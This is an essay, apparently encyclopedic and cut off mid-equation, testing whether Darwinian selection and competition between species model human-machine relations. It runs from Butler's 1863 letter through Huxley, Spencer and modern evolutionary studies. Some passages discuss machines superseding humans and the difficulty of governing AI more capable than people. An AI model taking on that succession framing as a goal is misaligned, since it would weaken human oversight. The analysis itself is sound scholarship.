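# Whether Darwinian competition is a sound model for relations between humans and intelligent machines

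## Natural selection, and Samuel Butler's claim of 1863 that machines undergo it

Some writers argue that machines evolve much as living things do and will in time displace humans, as a fitter species displaces a weaker one. Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, and by June 1863 Samuel Butler, an Englishman then farming sheep in New Zealand and later a novelist, had applied Darwin's theory to watches and steam engines. Later writers have applied it to computer programs, robots and large artificial intelligence (AI) models. Some critics reply that survival of the fittest governs nature but has no authority over human society. Others reply that machines do not evolve in any dangerous sense because engineers design and breed them.

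### Butler's letter of 1863

Butler's letter "Darwin among the Machines" appeared in the *Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, on 13 June 1863, signed "Cellarius", and is reprinted in full in his *Canterbury Pieces*. He suggests that all machinery descends from the lever, through the wedge, the screw and the pulley, to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, the largest steamship of the day. The watch, he says, descends from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and may one day leave them extinct. Some machines have useless parts that reveal an ancestor, like the rudimentary organs of animals. Butler also argues that machinery advances much faster than plants and animals do. People keep improving machines' power to regulate themselves, and he expects this power to do for machines one day what intellect has done for humans. He concludes that humans are making their own successors, and will eventually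 be to machines what the horse and the dog are to humans.

Butler expected machines to treat humans kindly. He reasoned that humans on the whole treat their livestock kindly because they live off it, and that machines would live off humans in the same way. Humans would feed and repair them, turn dead machines into new ones and, above all, build their young. If every animal in Great Britain except man died while all foreign trade stopped, he argued, the loss of human life would be fearful, and machines would be at least as badly off without mankind. But he added that this dependence would last only until machines had reproductive organs of their own, which he observed humans have every interest in giving them. The kindness he hoped for therefore rests on a condition that people are working to remove. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) puts this point into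 a mathematical model.

The letter ends with a call for war to the death against every machine of every sort. To anyone who objects that this is impossible, Butler answers that the objection proves human servitude has already begun. No evidence could count against this inference, because Butler treats a refusal to destroy the machines as proof that they rule.

Near the beginning of the letter, Butler wrote that among machines "subservience to the use of man" has played the part that natural selection plays among plants and animals. On this account, people choose which machines to build again. This is artificial selection, as in pigeon breeding, whereas in natural selection no one chooses which variants reproduce. Butler's title refers to Darwin, but the letter describes breeding for usefulness and gives no reason why that should produce a master.

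### Second thoughts, in 1865 and 1872

According to Butler's 1901 preface to *Erewhon*, the *Reasoner*, a London paper, published an enlarged version of his machine argument on 1 July 1865. Four weeks later, in a *Press* article titled *Lucubratio Ebria* (roughly "drunken night-thoughts"), he called the earlier view a mistake. He argued that people should not "animalise" machines or expect them to triumph over mankind, and that a machine is a limb humans keep outside the body. An umbrella, in his account, is an organ for wet weather, and a railway train is a foot that five hundred people can own at once.

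On this view, humans and their equipment form a single lineage, so there is no second species for humans to lose to. Butler holds that natural selection still operates, since it preserved the new mechanical limbs and later generations received them in modified form, but the contest is now between people who command many limbs and people who command few. The rich man who can attach a steamship to himself is more highly organised than the poor man who cannot. Butler does not call the man with a thousand horse-power better than the man with one, a caution that many later writers on the subject forgot.

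Both views reappear in *Erewhon*, Butler's satirical novel of 1872, about a traveller in a country that has destroyed its machines. The traveller translates "The Book of the Machines", the tract that persuaded the country to do it, which answers the obvious objection that machines cannot reproduce. The tract grants that no one will ever see two steam engines mate or their young play about the shed door. But it argues that a reproductive system is simply a system for reproduction, and that machines already make most other machines. Humans set them to it, but red clover also needs the humble bee (the bumblebee) to reproduce, and no one concludes that clover has no reproductive system. According to the tract, humans are part of the machines' reproductive system in the same way that the bee is part of the clover's.

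A stronger objection is that machines do not make their own kind, since the machine that makes thimbles is not itself a thimble. Butler's tract-writer replies that butterflies do not directly produce butterflies either, because an egg and a caterpillar come between, and that most ants and bees never breed at all. The tract-writer compares a steam engine to a city rather than a single animal, because each part has its own special breeders. This answers the objection about reproduction well, since a thing can reproduce with help from another species, as clover does with help from bees. But the comparison with clover leaves out control. Bees visit clover for nectar and do not deliberately improve it, whereas engineers compare new engines with old ones, reject designs they dislike and make new ones.

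The tract also answers the objection that machines must always remain servants because any machine that stops serving humans dies out. Its reply, which the letter of 1863 lacked, is that animals advance by struggling with one another, and humans do the struggling for machines, which cannot do it themselves. A manufacturer who neglects the best machinery falls behind his rivals and may go under. Owners are still free in a sense to choose which machines to develop, but competition limits their choice. The tract-writer adds that humans could no longer give machines up, because without tools and machine-made food the race would be extinct in six weeks. The argument from competition among owners is the strongest Butler made on the subject, and it does not assume that machines have intentions.

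In the novel Erewhon, the argument from dependence now comes from people who are complacent about machines. They hope machines will treat people as people treat horses, and they add that the change may take ten thousand years. The tract's author offers no refutation, saying only that he shrinks with horror from the thought that anything could supersede his race. A second Erewhonian replies that machines are extra human limbs, but he loses the debate, and the country destroys all the inventions of the previous 271 years.

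It is unclear how seriously Butler meant this. When reviewers took the chapters for a joke at Darwin's expense, he denied it in a letter to Darwin, *From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*. He called the theory that machines will supplant humans "obviously absurd" and said that he had developed it for fun. He had meant to show how easily a little ingenuity makes an absurd proposition plausible, and his hidden target was *The Analogy of Religion*, a 1736 work by the theologian Joseph Butler. By his own account, then, Samuel Butler wrote the founding text of the Darwinian argument about machines to show how analogies mislead. His intent is a reason to check the analogy step by step, but it does not show that the conclusion is false, because an argument meant to be bad can still be sound.

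### What selection requires

Natural selection is change in a population that comes about because some heritable variants leave more copies than others. The usual test for it comes from the American geneticist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's scheme to three conditions:

1. Variation: individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
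2. Differential reproduction: the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Heredity: parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations.

The third condition is a little too strict. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, describes a population in which tall individuals have more children and height runs in families. Average height rises in the next generation even if tall individuals no longer have an advantage. It is therefore enough for the trait to be heritable, even if fitness is not. Lewontin's later version of this condition requires only that the trait be heritable.

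The list does not mention DNA. Lewontin stated that a population would evolve whether offspring resembled their parents because of genes or culture. He also described experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues produced selection among molecules, with no living thing present. They mixed RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, with its building blocks and an enzyme that copies it. Copying errors produced mutants, and under some conditions a mutant multiplied faster than the original. One mutant tolerated a chemical that slows copying. With the chemical present, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1 minutes, so in 8.2 minutes the mutant would grow about seventeenfold and the original fourfold. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute, so neither had an advantage.

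Fitness is the expected number of copies or offspring that a variant leaves in a particular environment. It does not measure strength, intelligence or moral worth, though Butler sometimes conflated it with these qualities. In 1865 he wrote of a "moral government" of the world before man, under which the brave and strong came forward while the weak and bad perished. The machines in his 1863 letter are free of envy, greed and sin. Boudry and Friederich remark in *The Selfish Machine* that many early forecasts of machine evolution relied on this picture, in which selection drives life towards perfection and machines are the next step.

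Natural selection can act on the parts of an organism as well as on whole organisms. Lewontin counted tumours as natural selection among cells, because some cells escape the normal controls on division and crowd out their neighbours, and the patient may die. In a mutant strain of the mould *Neurospora*, defective mitochondria (the bodies in a cell that supply its energy) take over from healthy ones, apparently by suppressing their replication. In another mould, *Aspergillus*, a defective particle also gains on the normal kind inside each cell, but a mould with only defective particles dies, so selection among particles favours the defective kind while selection among whole moulds favours the normal kind. Biologists call anything that varies and leaves copies a unit of selection, so the particle and the whole mould are both units. A set of AI model weights (the numbers that training adjusts)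 and the firm that owns the model could also be two units on which selection has opposite effects.

Butler was right that machines undergo selection, at least minimally, by Lewontin's standard. Victorian steam engines varied, makers copied earlier designs, and some designs spread further than others. People did the choosing, but that does not matter here. Godfrey-Smith considers the distinction between natural and artificial selection theoretically unimportant within biology. He does not require variation to be random either, though he adds that selection may explain less where the variation already has a direction. But Lewontin's standard is so easy to meet that meeting it does not show which way machines will evolve.

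### The Price equation

For the direction of change there is an equation, which the population geneticist George Price published in the early 1970s. It applies to any two sets with lines of descent between them, whether the members are genes, people or programs. Let *z* be a trait that one can measure, and *w* the relative fitness of each parent, meaning its number of descendants divided by the average number. (Here *w* counts the descendants a parent did leave, or in a forecast those it will probably leave.) Let Δ*z* be the difference between a parent's trait and the average trait of its descendants. Then the change in the population's average, Δz̄, is

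Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* Δ*z*)

The change in a trait's average equals a selection term, Cov(*w*, *z*), plus a transmission term, E(*w* Δ*z*). The selection term is the covariance of fitness and trait, which is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more descendants. The transmission term is the average change between parent and offspring, with more weight on parents that have many offspring. Frank (2011) points out in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* that a parent that reproduces little therefore contributes little to the transmission term.

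The proof takes one line of algebra. Let *q* be the share of the population that belongs to a given type, *q*′ the share of the next generation that descends from it, and *z*′ the average trait of those descendants. The new average is the sum of *q*′*z*′ over all the types and the old average is the sum of *qz*. Subtract the old from the new, then add and take away the sum of *q*′*z*, and the difference falls into two parts:

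Δz̄ = Σ(*q*′ − *q*)*z* + Σ*q*′(*z*′ − *z*)

The left-hand sum, which equals the covariance, measures the effect of changing the shares while the traits stay fixed. The right-hand sum measures the effect of changes in the traits. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, stresses that the right-hand sum covers everything selection leaves out, including new food sources and lightning strikes.

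An invented example shows how the terms can oppose each other. Three AI assistants start with equal numbers of copies but differ in agreeableness, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Users prefer the more agreeable assistants, so those leave more copies.

| Assistant | Agreeableness | Relative fitness | Share before | Share after | Agreeableness of successor after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
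| A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0.0 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0.6 |

Average agreeableness begins at 0.5. If every successor is an exact copy, the transmission term is zero, and selection raises the average by 0.1, to 0.2 × 1/6 + 0.5 × 1/3 + 0.8 × 1/2 = 0.6. Suppose instead that the developers dislike flattery and retrain every successor to be 0.2 less agreeable than its parent. The shares change as before, so the selection term is still +0.1, but the transmission term is −0.2 and the average falls by 0.1, to 0.4. All of Lewontin's conditions hold, because the assistants vary, they pass on their differences, and the agreeable ones leave more copies. Yet the assistants become less agreeable on average, even though selection favours agreeableness.

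Godfrey-Smith reports an example from the philosopher Robert Brandon. Twelve individuals differ in wealth, the richer ones have more offspring, and rich parents tend to have rich children, but offspring also tend to end up somewhat poorer than their parents. These effects cancel out, so the next generation has exactly the same distribution of wealth as the last. A population can therefore meet Lewontin's conditions without changing, and if it does change, the conditions don't determine the direction.

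In the table's example, if the developers retrain only the successors of assistant C, again by 0.2, the transmission term is 1/2 × −0.2 = −0.1, which is enough on its own to stop the rise. The same retraining of A's successors has a third of the effect, because A leaves a third as many copies. So whoever trains the most widely copied model has the most influence on the average. If the developers leave the assistants alone and the three lineages keep the same relative rates of copying, the next round adds only about 0.07, and the average can never pass 0.8, the level of the most agreeable assistant at the start. Raising it further would require new variants, which in living things arise mainly through mutation and in AI models come from training, which developers largely control.

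The speed of machines' progress, from the thirteenth-century clock to the pocket watch, alarmed Butler most, but fast progress is not by itself evidence that selection among machines is strong. When an engineer improves a design between one batch and the next, the change belongs to the transmission term and would happen even if every design sold equally well.

Some biologists think the Price equation is worthless. Frank quotes Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield, who call it the mathematical equivalent of a tautology, and Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues, who compare it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice that to win you must score one goal more than your opponent. Frank, who had called the equation a tautology himself, accepts the word but answers that much of mathematics consists of writing one thing in two equivalent ways. The critics have a point about prediction, since the equation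 cannot explain why users prefer agreeable assistants or predict whether they still will next year. It also covers only a single step unless one adds assumptions, as the figure of 0.07 required. It is useful in a dispute like this one because it shows that a writer who argues from "the agreeable ones spread" to "assistants will grow more agreeable" has left out a term.

### Selection within a population, and competition between species

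Nothing in the table refers to humans. Assistant C's share of the copies rises from a third to a half, while the human population could rise, fall or stay the same. Natural selection changes the make-up of one population, whereas competition between species involves two populations that hold back each other's growth, usually because both need the same scarce resource. Ecologists have had separate equations for such competition since the 1920s. Popular talk of a "fitter species" conflates selection with competition between species.

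Natural selection and competition can each happen without the other. Lewontin wrote that if two strains of bacteria have more broth than they can use, the strain that divides faster will make up a growing share of the total. This is natural selection, though neither strain takes anything from the other. Conversely, one species of weed may crowd out another without either evolving, if the plants within each species are genetically identical.

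Lewontin's conditions permit describing humans and AI systems as two variants in one population of intelligent agents, since he meant them to apply to species as well as to organisms. On this description the fitter variant's share of the population rises, but the other variant's numbers need not fall. Suppose the number of humans goes from 8 to 9 billion while the number of AI copies goes from 1 to 20 billion. The human share of the total drops from 89 to 31 per cent, even though there are a billion more people than before. To show that the number of humans would fall, one has to make the ecological case that AI systems take something humans need.

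Butler distinguished competition among machines from competition between machines and humans, though he gave the distinction to the side he meant to mock. The complacent Erewhonians expect machines to fight one another forever, with humans conducting the struggle for them, without coming into conflict with humans. This is a coherent possibility. Rival breeds of sheepdog, for example, compete for places on farms without leaving the shepherd worse off. But the Erewhonians cannot show that machines will continue to need humans.

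The Darwinian argument thus depends on the answers to three questions, and evidence on one of them does not settle the others:

- Do AI systems undergo natural selection? If they do, it also matters whether the selection is blind or whether people choose which systems to copy, and how much of the change comes from selection at all.
- Would selection set AI systems against humans? Selection among dogs has mostly produced animals that get on with people, and selection among rats has not.
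- Would a fitter successor be a better one? Fitness counts copies, and a tumour has plenty of it for a while. Butler's remark about the man with a thousand horse-power applies to any machine that might one day outnumber or outlast the human race.

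## From 1864 to today: whether survival of the fittest governs human society

A common reply to the prediction that machines will displace humans by natural selection is that selection governs wild nature, while laws and morals govern human society. The English biologist Thomas Henry Huxley developed this argument most fully, between 1888 and 1894. He was writing about poverty and the duties of government, not machines, and his main opponent was the philosopher Herbert Spencer, who wanted selection to take its course among people.

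### Spencer, Darwin and the poor

Spencer introduced "survival of the fittest" in October 1864, in an instalment of his *Principles of Biology*, as another name for natural selection. Alfred Russel Wallace, who had discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, welcomed the phrase because "natural selection" kept leading readers to imagine an intelligent chooser. According to the Darwin Correspondence Project's *Survival of the fittest*, he crossed out the older term throughout his own copy of the *Origin* and pencilled in Spencer's words. Darwin put both terms in a chapter heading from the fifth edition onwards but declined to give up "natural selection". In 1871 James Martineau, a Unitarian philosopher, misread the new phrase too, taking it to mean survival of the better, and Spencer had to correct him.

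Spencer formed his political views before he coined the phrase "survival of the fittest". In 1851, eight years before the *Origin*, he wrote that predators do a herd good by removing its sickly and slow members, and that the starvation of the idle does mankind good in the same way. He reprinted the passage in *The Sins of Legislators* (1884) and added that a third of a century of evidence had strengthened it. He argued there that animals treat their young and their adults by opposite rules. Parents give most to the offspring that can do least, or the species would vanish in a generation. Adults get food and shelter in proportion to their abilities, and if the least able adults got the most, the species would degenerate and lose ground to its rivals. Spencer thought that societies compete much as varieties of a species do, so a government that taxes the able to feed the incapable weakens its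 own society. He allowed private charity, which he expected to favour the deserving, and he despised people who pitied the poor at home while approving the extermination of "inferior races" abroad.

Spencer assumed, without testing it, that many adults are poor because of inherited defects. He also used "fittest" in two senses, and so treated his own ranking of people by merit as a finding of biology. He complained that his contemporaries were furthering the "survival of the unfittest", meaning that incapable people were raising too many children. But in biology, people who leave more offspring are fitter, whatever Spencer thought of their character.

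Darwin, in *The Descent of Man* (1871, revised in 1874), shared some of Spencer's worry but rejected the remedy. He wrote that asylums, poor laws and vaccination preserve people who would once have died young, and that no cattle breeder would doubt that this harms the race. But people help the helpless out of sympathy, and he thought suppressing it would damage the noblest part of human nature. Neglecting the weak, he argued, would mean accepting an overwhelming evil now for a benefit that might never come. Darwin also noticed that some institutions have selective effects that nobody intends. Conscription, for example, sends the strongest young men to war, where many die or miss their best years for marrying, while weaker men stay at home and have families.

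Darwin also saw a difficulty in explaining morality. A man who will die for his comrades often leaves no children, so selection within a tribe should work against courage and loyalty. But a tribe with many such men will usually defeat a tribe with few. Darwin concluded that morality could spread as some tribes defeated others, and that praise and blame would encourage it within each tribe. He applied similar reasoning to the conquests of his own time, and defenders of empire could use it with little change. He wrote that "civilised" nations were everywhere supplanting "barbarous" ones, mainly through their arts.

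### Huxley's garden

*Jungle versus Garden*, a guide to Huxley's writings, traces his disagreement with Spencer to an essay of 1871, but his main argument starts with *The Struggle for Existence in Human Society* (1888). Huxley wrote that anyone who calls nature kind for making the deer swift must also call it cruel for making the wolf a good tracker. Because these judgments cancel out, he concluded that nature is "non-moral". He also rejected the idea, which comforted some evolutionists, that the perfection of descendants makes up for the suffering of their ancestors. Eohippus, a small early relative of the horse, gets no compensation when a descendant wins the Derby millions of years later. Descendants do not always improve, either. If the Earth cooled enough, only organisms as simple as the algae that redden polar snow would survive.

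In Huxley's account, society began when people exchanged war among themselves for peace, and its purpose is to limit the struggle for existence among its members. Population growth threatens that peace. He imagined an Atlantis whose people are all perfectly virtuous and whose land yields exactly enough food. If there were ten more people, someone would have to go short, however virtuous they all were. Britain at the time had 36 million people and was adding more than 300,000 a year, while its soil fed less than half of them. The British had to sell manufactures abroad to buy food, which drew them into a struggle for existence with neighbours as peaceful as they were.

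In a lecture at Oxford in 1893, Huxley called the two sides the cosmic process and the ethical process. In the cosmic process, competition results in the survival of whoever suits the conditions, while the ethical process uses self-restraint and mutual help to fit as many people as possible to survive. He told his audience that ethical progress depends on combating the cosmic process, and some of them thought he had stopped believing in evolution. He replied in 1894 with a long introduction, the Prolegomena to *Evolution and Ethics*, which uses the garden outside his window as its main example.

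Wild grasses and gorse had competed for the soil for thousands of years until, three or four years before Huxley wrote, people walled off a patch, dug up the native plants and put in others. In the wild, plants multiply without limit, hundreds compete for a place that will feed one, and those that suit the conditions survive. A gardener thins the plants to give each enough room and alters the conditions to suit the ones he wants. He has to keep working, because without him the walls would decay, the weeds would return, and in a century or two little would remain except foundations. Critics objected that the gardener is himself a product of nature and so cannot oppose it. Huxley answered that when a man pulls on a string with both hands to break it, his arms oppose each other even though both draw on the same strength.

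The garden has no struggle for existence, but it still has selection. Huxley pointed out that garden plants still vary and pass on their traits, so a gardener who keeps the seedlings he likes and destroys the rest can turn wild kale into a cabbage. To consider whether a ruler could do the same with people, Huxley imagined a colony under an administrator as far above the colonists as they are above their cattle. The administrator ends the struggle among them by guaranteeing each a living, but the population then grows until it fills the land, and he must weed out the surplus as a gardener would.

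Huxley rejected this scheme partly because he thought no human being was wise enough to run it. He doubted that even the keenest judge of character could look at a hundred children under fourteen and pick out the future good citizens. A people that tried to breed itself, he wrote, would be like pigeons acting as their own pigeon-fancier. He also objected that weeding people out would destroy the feelings that hold a society together. People restrain themselves because they love their children, share one another's feelings almost by reflex, and above all dread their neighbours' contempt, which Huxley thought restrained them more than the law did. Conscience grows out of these feelings, and people who trained themselves to discard the weak would have little of it left.

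Huxley then claimed that nearly everyone in the most civilised societies is sure of a living, so the struggle for existence "can play no important part within them". People still compete for wealth and position, which he called the means of enjoyment. Perhaps a twentieth of the population lived in such misery that many starved, but they had children before they died. Huxley asked what sort of sheep breeder would leave the worst fifty of a thousand sheep on a barren common until the weakest died, and then return the survivors to the flock. He offered weak evidence that the English had not changed since Tudor times, namely that Shakespeare's characters still resembled them.

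In Huxley's Prolegomena, this peace holds only within the colony. His colonists begin by driving out Tasmania's native plants, animals and people, as British settlers there had done. Cooperating with one another makes them better able to compete with outsiders, and Huxley thought that if a people followed the golden rule towards everyone, others would soon become masters of the earth. His argument therefore applies only to those whom a society has already admitted.

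### Kropotkin, Dewey and Moore

The Russian geographer and anarchist Peter Kropotkin thought Huxley had slandered nature. In *Mutual Aid*, Kropotkin (1902) recalled travelling as a young man through eastern Siberia and northern Manchuria, where animals struggled severely against a climate that killed them in enormous numbers. Even where animals were plentiful, he looked eagerly for a bitter struggle over food within a species and failed to find it. If animals help one another, people who do so are not acting against nature. Anarcho, in a guide also titled *Mutual Aid*, quotes him as holding that mutual aid is "as much a law of nature as mutual struggle", although his critics often accuse him of denying conflict altogether.

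Kropotkin was right that cooperation is natural, and Huxley had partly conceded this by tracing human society to the family and admiring the beehive. But selection still acts on animals that cooperate. If musk oxen that stand together against wolves rear more calves than those that scatter, selection favours standing together. A snowstorm can also select among animals that never fight, if some inherit thicker coats than others.

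The American philosopher John Dewey liked Huxley's garden analogy but drew a different lesson from it. In *Evolution and Ethics*, Dewey (1898) argued that a gardener works within nature, using water, light and foreign plants from one part of it to change another. He also argued that Huxley contradicted himself, because the struggle for existence inside society cannot both have ended and be the tenacious enemy that morality must keep fighting. Dewey's solution was that the conditions have changed. People now live in an environment made largely of other people, with their habits and demands, so conduct that once helped a tiger survive now ruins a citizen. He imagined a tribe considering killing its sick and aged to gain an edge in war. Its leader objects that caring for them will teach the tribe foresight and loyalty, and that no rival without those habits will be able to withstand it.

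Dewey added that selection no longer has to work through death, because schools and public opinion encourage some kinds of conduct and punish others within a single lifetime. This uses "selection" too broadly. When a school changes how a pupil behaves, no variant has left more copies than another, and the change belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation. It becomes selection only if people imitate some habits more than others. Dewey also concluded that whoever is fittest under the whole of existing conditions is the best, and that the unfit are practically the anti-social. This does not follow, because existing conditions can favor harmful conduct, as they do under a government that rewards informers.

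In 1903 the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore criticized Spencer for constantly using "more evolved" as if it meant "higher", which Darwin's theory does not imply. Moore remarked that the displacement of Native Americans by Europeans showed only which side could more easily kill the other. What is more evolved may also be better, but that requires separate proof. Spencer did sometimes argue that more evolved conduct is better because it brings more pleasure. In that case pleasure is what makes the conduct good, and its degree of evolution is at most a sign of that. Moore's objection is decisive against anyone who infers merit from survival, but it does not rule out a worse competitor winning.

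### How people used the doctrine

Americans gave Spencer his warmest reception. In *Man with a Plan*, Shapin (2007) describes the excitement over his 1882 visit to New York and how admirers used his books to justify laissez-faire capitalism. If competition is a law of nature and produces progress, any institution that hinders it looks unnatural.

Spencer had told the state to leave reproduction alone, but eugenicists wanted it to decide who should have children, as Huxley's imaginary administrator does. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under such laws in the twentieth century. Nazi Germany sterilised about 400,000 under a law of 1933 and later murdered disabled patients. After 1945 these crimes discredited eugenics. Geneticists had also shown that sterilisation would remove rare recessive conditions only very slowly, since most people who carry the genes for them are healthy.

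Historians disagree about how many people held the doctrine called "social Darwinism", and who they were. Richard Hofstadter popularised the label in *Social Darwinism in American Thought* (1944), where he argued that Darwinian ideas had done much to support American conservatism. Robert Bannister replied in *Social Darwinism* (1979) that hardly anyone had claimed the name, that critics had used it mainly as an accusation, and that businessmen more often defended themselves with older economic and religious ideas. Spencer's defenders add that he approved of charity and opposed wars of conquest. Whichever historian is right, we cannot infer merit from survival.

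### Whether selection still acts on people

Biologists can now test Huxley's factual claim, and it was wrong even for his own time. In the late nineteenth century, roughly a quarter of English children died before age five, many from infections that some people inherit more resistance to than others. Today about one in two hundred die that young. Selection through childhood deaths is therefore much weaker than it was, but selection can still act through differences in how many children people have.

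Milot, Mayer and colleagues (2011), in *Evidence for evolution in response to natural selection in a contemporary human population*, studied Île aux Coudres, an island in the St Lawrence River in Quebec, where church registers record families over many generations. Women who had their first child earlier left more descendants, and age at first birth ran in families. Over 140 years the average age at first birth fell from about 26 to 22. The researchers used family trees to estimate each woman's inherited tendency towards early motherhood, and concluded that most of the fall was due to genes rather than changing customs. Relatives on a small island share both, so their effects are hard to separate, but the case for selection itself is strong. The islanders were evolving even though they lived in a settled, peaceful society with laws and a church.

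In a rich country, selection can push the other way. In *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017) scored Icelanders by adding up many small genetic differences associated with longer schooling. Among 109,120 people, those with higher scores had fewer children and had them later, even when the researchers compared people with equal schooling. Among 129,808 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990, the average score fell by about 0.01 standard deviations per decade, which is fast for evolution but very slow on the scale of human history. Over the same eighty years, Icelanders came to spend far longer in school because the country built schools and paid for them, and this social change was much larger than the slight negative effect of selection.

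Huxley's fear about population has so far held up no better than his claim about selection. He thought people would multiply until the struggle for food returned, but the birth rate in England and Wales was already falling when he wrote. It dropped from nearly five children per woman in the 1870s to about two in the 1930s. The world average has since fallen from about five in the 1960s to a little over two. People had fewer children as their societies grew richer. Huxley did not foresee this, though Spencer had argued since 1852 that fertility would fall as civilisation advanced.

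Selection still operates when most families are small, because a person with four children leaves more copies of their genes than a person with none. The Amish, a Christian community in North America, usually have large families, and most members stay in the community. They have grown from about 5,000 people in 1900 to about 400,000 today. If parents reliably pass on a preference for large families, through genes or upbringing, that preference will spread and the average birth rate may rise again, so Huxley could still turn out to be right, though it would take centuries.

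### Selection between groups, firms and states

Darwin's idea that moral tribes outcompete others has a modern successor, cultural group selection. On this theory, groups differ in their customs, members pass the customs on, and groups with better customs grow, attract imitators or absorb their neighbours. The Price equation gives the condition under which a costly cooperative custom can spread in this way. Let *F* be the share of all variation in the custom that lies between groups, with the rest lying between members of the same group. Let *B* measure how much a group gains from having more cooperators, and *C* how much a cooperator loses relative to others in the same group. Selection between groups then pushes the custom up in proportion to *F* × *B*, and selection within groups pushes it down in proportion to (1 − *F*) × *C*. The custom spreads if

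*B* / *C* > (1 − *F*) / *F*

In *Culture rather than genes provides greater scope for the evolution of large-scale human prosociality*, Bell, Richerson and McElreath (2009) estimated *F* for neighbouring countries. For genes it was about 0.005, so the benefit to the group would have to be about 199 times the loss to the individual. For answers to a survey about values and beliefs it was about 0.08, which lowers the ratio to 11.5. Marriage and migration mix the genes of neighbouring peoples, but newcomers tend to adopt local customs, so cultural differences last. The estimates show that selection between groups has more room to act on culture than on genes, but not that such selection has happened.

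Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995), in *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, looked for evidence of cultural group selection in anthropologists' records from New Guinea. Between about 2 and 31 per cent of local groups broke up or died out in each generation, depending on the region, often after defeat in war. At those rates, a single useful custom would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread. The process is therefore real but much too slow to explain most social change, unless groups also imitate successful neighbours without a war.

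The evidence is stronger for firms. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2006), in *Market Selection, Reallocation, and Restructuring in the U.S. Retail Trade Sector in the 1990s*, followed individual shops and found that nearly all the growth in output per worker came from productive new shops replacing unproductive ones that closed, while shops that stayed open improved little. Many of the new shops belonged to national chains, which copy a working format from town to town, so retail has heredity as well as selection. States have gone through something similar. The sociologist Charles Tilly counted about 500 more or less independent political units in Europe in 1500 and about 25 in 1900.

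The psychologist Steven Pinker objects to the whole approach in *The False Allure of Group Selection* (2012). He argues that an empire that conquers its neighbours grows larger but does not leave more copies of itself, and that rulers design their institutions, so ordinary history explains the outcome without Darwin. This is a good objection to loose talk about the evolution of states, because states are few and rarely copy one another whole. It is weaker against the study of shops, where chains open many near-identical branches and others fail in the market. Deliberate design does not rule out Darwinian selection, since Lewontin's conditions do not require blind variation.

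Taken literally, the claim that society has escaped selection is false, because people still differ in how many descendants they leave, as do customs and firms. But Huxley was right that institutions change what selection favours, and this matters more. On a Quebec island, women who became mothers early left more descendants, and large armies changed which young men became fathers. A country that enforces contracts and punishes theft lets honest traders prosper where robbers otherwise would. Institutions can just as easily reward bad conduct, and whether they favour anything worth having is a separate question, as Moore insisted.

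### What the argument needs before it can cover machines

This narrower version could apply to machines, because it does not depend on what kind of thing is being selected. Whoever sets the terms on which people copy AI systems influences which systems spread, much as a breeder does with dogs. But Huxley's account relies on conditions that may not hold for machines. People in his society restrain themselves mainly out of sympathy and fear of contempt, which they inherited from social ancestors. AI systems have no such ancestors, so their developers would have to train something equivalent into them or rely on outside control. Huxley also made his administrator far more intelligent than the colonists, and even then he thought that humans could not fill the post. People governing machines more capable than themselves would be in an even weaker position.

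The makers of machines also compete with one another, and any competitor who practises restraint alone is at a disadvantage. A Victorian mill owner who wanted shorter hours for children could afford them more easily once Parliament imposed the same hours on his rivals. Competing nations have no comparable authority over them. Huxley saw this problem in 1888, when he wrote in *The Struggle for Existence in Human Society* that if some nation had to starve, the modern world had no oracle to say which. He advised Britain to train its workers and win, and he called the local tax that paid for schools a war tax. The firms and militaries that now compete over AI have the same reason to treat domestic order as a means of beating foreign rivals.

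States have sometimes restrained themselves without a ruler over them. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal found in *State Death* (2007) that conquest often wiped out whole states before 1945 and has almost never done so since, which she attributes largely to a norm against it that the United States helped to enforce. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 severely strained that norm, but it had held for decades among armed rivals. Breaches were easy to detect because everyone can see an army cross a border. A large data centre is also hard to hide, but an outsider cannot tell which AI systems are running inside it or how many copies exist. Rival states that agreed to limit such systems would therefore have to let inspectors in.

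## 1926 to 2019: how species exclude, tolerate and help one another

Huxley contrasted the peace of his garden with a wild state in which hundreds of plants compete for each place. Wild species that need the same things sometimes drive each other out, but many live side by side for thousands of years, and some cannot survive without each other. Since the 1920s ecologists have worked out when to expect each outcome, so anyone who takes nature as the model for humans and machines has to say which outcome they mean.

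### The equations of competition

In 1904 the American ornithologist Joseph Grinnell wrote that two species with nearly the same food habits would not stay evenly balanced for long in one region, because one would crowd out the other. His paper contains no mathematics, as Lobry (2025) notes in *Évolution du principe d'exclusion compétitive*. The Italian mathematician Vito Volterra put the idea into equations in 1926, and the American Alfred Lotka analysed them further in 1932.

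They build on the growth of a single population in a limited space. A few individuals multiply almost freely, but growth slows as the space fills and stops when the population reaches a maximum, which ecologists call the carrying capacity. Gause, in *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), measured this with *Paramecium caudatum*, a single-celled organism that eats bacteria. He put five individuals in half a cubic centimetre of food solution. The population achieved about 95 per cent of its potential growth on the first day and less than 2 per cent on the fourth, and it levelled off at about 375 individuals.

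When a second species shares the space, each also takes up room that the other could have filled:

d*N*₁/d*t* = *b*₁*N*₁ (*K*₁ − *N*₁ − *αN*₂) / *K*₁

d*N*₂/d*t* = *b*₂*N*₂ (*K*₂ − *N*₂ − *βN*₁) / *K*₂

- *N*₁ and *N*₂ are the numbers of each species, and d*N*₁/d*t* and d*N*₂/d*t* are the rates at which those numbers change.
- *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the rates at which an individual of each species would multiply if it had unlimited room.
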